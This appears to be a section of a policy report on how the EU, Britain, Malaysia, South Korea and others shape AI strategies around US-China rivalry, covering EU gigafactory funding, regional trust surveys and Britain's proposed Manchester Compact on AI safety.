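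The EU's planned AI gigafactories are still far from finished. According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), four of the seven sites must have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and the other three at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. If each chip has the computing power of four to six Nvidia H100s, the seven sites together would have two to three times the computing power that SpaceX's Colossus 2 had in November 2026. American companies will have built much more by the time the EU sites open.

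The EU and its member states will promise in advance to buy computing time at the planned AI gigafactories, and companies will raise the money to build them. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU can promise at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment and that member states must at least match that amount. Together they would cover about a third, which fits the plan's €10 billion of public money and €20 billion of private money.

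Only €1 billion of EU money is firm. Another €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which member states haven't agreed on. With matching national money, the firm public total is about €2 billion, a fifteenth of the €30 billion in the headlines. Even the full €30 billion is about 4% of what American companies are expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026.

The timetable has slipped too. EuroHPC JU, the EU body that runs the tender, set a deadline of 12 November 2026 and expected sites to be chosen in early 2027 and to open within 18 months, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). In October, the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids three weeks before the original deadline is weak evidence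 of a lack of interest, because companies often submit at the last moment.

A better sign of trouble came on 5 November, when EuroHPC JU postponed the deadline for one of the tender's two parts to February 2027 to give member states time to commit funds. Industry has shown some interest, however. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nokia, Telia and three other companies plan to bid with linked sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden.

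The plan may not make Europe much more independent. The chips will still be American (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). The tender also lets large foreign cloud companies rent capacity as main customers, and their services may be exempt from the sites' sovereignty conditions. Open Future thinks the EU allows this because European demand may not fill the sites at first. Europe would still gain local jurisdiction over the buildings and a guaranteed share of computing time for public use.

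### AI sovereignty and falling behind

"AI sovereignty" usually means a country's ability to develop, run and control AI without another country's permission. Governments use the term for different policies, from training a national model to renting an American cloud service with local staff. South Korea calls its national model project "sovereign AI", and EuroHPC JU describes the gigafactories as "sovereign AI computing infrastructure".

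Sovereignty language differs from race language because many countries can become less dependent at the same time. Warnings about falling behind are closer to race language, since they assume that countries are on the same path. For example, South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, said in his November 2025 budget speech that a country that is a day late in the AI era falls a generation behind.

European leaders argue both for reducing technological dependence and for catching up with the United States and China. At their meeting in Dublin on 13 November 2026, European Council President António Costa called for fewer "critical dependencies", and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said technological sovereignty would take at least €500 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für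 KI-Wettbewerb* (2026), in the Austrian magazine Trend, reports that the talks were largely about catching up with the two countries. Two weeks later, the Commission received a "blueprint" for closing what it sees as a widening gap with both. But not all member states want less American technology. Ireland, where many American companies have their European headquarters, defended US technology, according to the headline of NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026).

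### Alignment: Britain

A country that aligns with one power accepts its technology and security rules in return for investment, access or protection. Britain made such a choice in July 2020, when it banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered operators to remove all existing Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Ministers expected the restrictions on Huawei to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. They said new American sanctions on Huawei had changed their assessment.

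In September 2025, Britain and the United States signed a Technology Prosperity Deal that covers AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. American companies promised £31 billion of investment around the same time, including £22 billion from Microsoft. The deal isn't legally binding, and under its terms it depends on progress in wider trade talks. In December 2025, the United States suspended it while pressing Britain over its tax on digital companies and its food standards.

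Britain aligned with the United States and gained promises of data centres and close cooperation between the two countries' AI testing bodies. In return, it gave up cheaper Chinese equipment and became more exposed to American pressure on unrelated issues. Alignment also didn't guarantee access to American models. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to withdraw its newest models from foreigners, it made no exception for allies.

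### Hedging: Malaysia

Hedging means keeping useful ties with both the United States and China to avoid depending on either. Malaysia presents this as a selling point, and when Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim launched its chip strategy in May 2024, he offered the country as the "most neutral and non-aligned" place to make semiconductors.

Malaysia's cheap land and electricity and its closeness to Singapore attracted both American and Chinese companies. In May 2024, Microsoft promised to invest $2.2 billion over four years and Google promised $2 billion. A month later, the Malaysian government announced that ByteDance planned to invest about $2.1 billion. In March 2025, Malaysia also agreed to pay the British-based company Arm $250 million over ten years for chip designs and training, so that local companies could design their own chips.

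Hedging has helped Malaysia attract large investments, including in data centres, and join China's World AI Cooperation Organization without breaking with Washington. It has been much less effective at securing American chips. Malaysia's access to them has become less predictable, since its own export permits didn't keep it off Washington's licence list.

### Domestic capacity: South Korea

South Korea wants to become one of the world's top three AI powers, which in practice means third behind the United States and China. In August 2025, its science ministry chose five teams to build national models, with a budget of about ₩530 billion ($380 million) and a goal of reaching 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry planned to test the teams about every six months and keep the best two.

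The terms required original work. In January 2026, the ministry dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, because its model used a ready-made component from Alibaba's Qwen to process images. It also dropped another team, NC AI, for its low scores. LG, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage advanced.

South Korea gained several models that local companies understand and can change without foreign permission. Building on an existing model, as Singapore did with Sea-Lion, which is based on Qwen, would have been faster and cheaper, and might have produced stronger models. South Korea's models still depend on American chips, whose supply Washington could restrict. In October 2025, Nvidia said it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and companies such as Samsung.

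### Surveys of trust

*The State of Southeast Asia* (Lin, Martinus and colleagues, 2026), an annual survey by the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, polled 2,008 Southeast Asian officials, researchers, businesspeople and other opinion-makers in January and February 2026. If the region had to align with one power, 52.0% would choose China and 48.0% the United States. The United States had led narrowly in 2025.

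| Country | Would choose China, 2025 | Would choose China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 72.2% | 80.1% |
| Malaysia | 70.8% | 68.0% |
| Singapore | 47.1% | 66.3% |
| Vietnam | 26.5% | 40.8% |
| Philippines | 13.6% | 23.2% |

The average counts each country equally. Weighting by population would raise China's share to about 57%, because Indonesia has two fifths of the region's people. The 2026 average includes Timor-Leste for the first time, but without it China would still lead with 51.4%. The institute doesn't survey a random sample, so small changes between years may only reflect differences in who answered.

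Respondents who would choose China don't necessarily trust it. More people trusted the United States (44.0%) than China (39.8%), and Japan was the most trusted, at 65.6%. Only 6.3% thought Southeast Asia had to choose between the two powers, while 55.2% wanted its regional organisation, ASEAN, to become more resilient and united. Fulcrum, the institute's commentary site, describes both powers as indispensable, China for trade and supply chains and the United States for security, technology and investment.

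Dissatisfaction with Washington may be one reason for the swing towards China. The Council on Foreign Relations (2026) reports that more than half of respondents named American leadership as a top geopolitical concern. In Fulcrum's *A Harder Balance to Keep in Southeast Asia*, Joanne Lin, who helped write the survey report, concludes that the region still prefers not to take sides but finds this position harder to sustain.

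These questions are about general alignment, so they are only indirect evidence on AI. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries about AI more directly. A median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. People may therefore welcome European rules even where they use American or Chinese products.

### The Manchester Compact and other rules

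Some governments try to shape the rules for AI instead of competing to build it. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also applies to foreign companies that sell AI there. But in November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying some of the act's strictest requirements, partly to help European companies compete.

Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker in September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, sets out four aims:

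- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and is offering its expertise to other countries. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. That could make international rules easier to negotiate, but it also means Britain is asking other countries to accept checks that it hasn't yet made compulsory at home.

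The G20 includes both powers and works by consensus, so either could block or weaken the compact. The compact's main principle, that humans must always keep control of AI, is very close to what Xi told Trump in Shenzhen. China may therefore agree to it easily, but would find independent checks on its developers much harder to accept. Trump has rejected global AI regulation, so voluntary standards are more likely than binding ones. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which the American chip rule covers, aren't G20 members and would have to rely on others to represent them.

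Britain has some experience of bringing the United States and China together. Both signed the declaration of its 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement but the United States and Britain refused, which may weaken Britain's claim to be neutral.

### Whether the rivalry explains these policies

A country's AI policy can respond to the rivalry between the United States and China, to its dependence on one of them, or to conditions at home. Only a response to the rivalry would mean that the competition has spread. A government's stated reasons help identify what it is responding to, although they aren't always its real motives.

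| Government | Reasons in its own statements | Most likely role of US-China rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| EU, gigafactories | Competitiveness and strategic autonomy | Indirect, through fear of dependence |
| Britain, Huawei ban | Security risks after American sanctions | Direct |
| Canada, 2025 recruitment | Research and economic growth | Small, since American visa and research policy created the opportunity |
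| Malaysia, chip strategy | Investment and neutrality | Direct, as a selling point |
| South Korea, national models | A place in the top three and technological independence | Partial, alongside industrial growth |
| India, IndiaAI Mission | Self-reliance and wider access to AI | Small |

The EU's plan for seven AI gigafactories is meant partly to reduce its dependence on foreign technology, a problem it would have even if the United States and China were on good terms. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026) gives this dependence as a reason, saying that over 80% of key digital products, services and infrastructure come from outside the EU. A European Council note for the Dublin meeting also cited reliance on overseas chips, clouds and models, according to EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026). ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7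 AI gigafactories* (2026) presents the plan as an attempt to catch up with the United States and China, but EuroHPC JU's announcement names neither country.

The timing of early national AI programmes is also evidence against a single cause. Canada published a national AI strategy in March 2017, four months before China's plan, and the UAE appointed a minister for AI that October, so neither could have been responding to the chip controls of 2022. The rivalry probably made later programmes larger and more urgent, but nobody has measured by how much.

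### More bargaining power or less choice

Jared Cohen of Goldman Sachs argued in 2023 that "geopolitical swing states" can profit from competition between the great powers because each power wants their support. A country with money, energy or a useful location can ask for more when it has two possible partners. Malaysia has attracted investment from both the United States and China, which fits this view, as does Qatar's chip agreement with Washington.

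Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said at Davos in January 2026 that countries which negotiate alone with a great power do so from weakness and compete to be the most accommodating. On AI, he wanted democracies to work together so that they wouldn't be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are very large cloud companies). Britain's experience fits his point about negotiating alone, since the US government used a technology deal to press for changes to British taxes and food rules.

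Both accounts are right about different parts of the AI industry. Countries have gained choice in data centre investment and in models, where Chinese open-weight releases compete with American services. They have lost choice in advanced chips, where the United States attaches more conditions and China has little to export. Countries that make something both powers need are in the best position. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix produce most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, a component of nearly every advanced AI chip. South Korea may therefore have more influence through its memory factories than through its national models.
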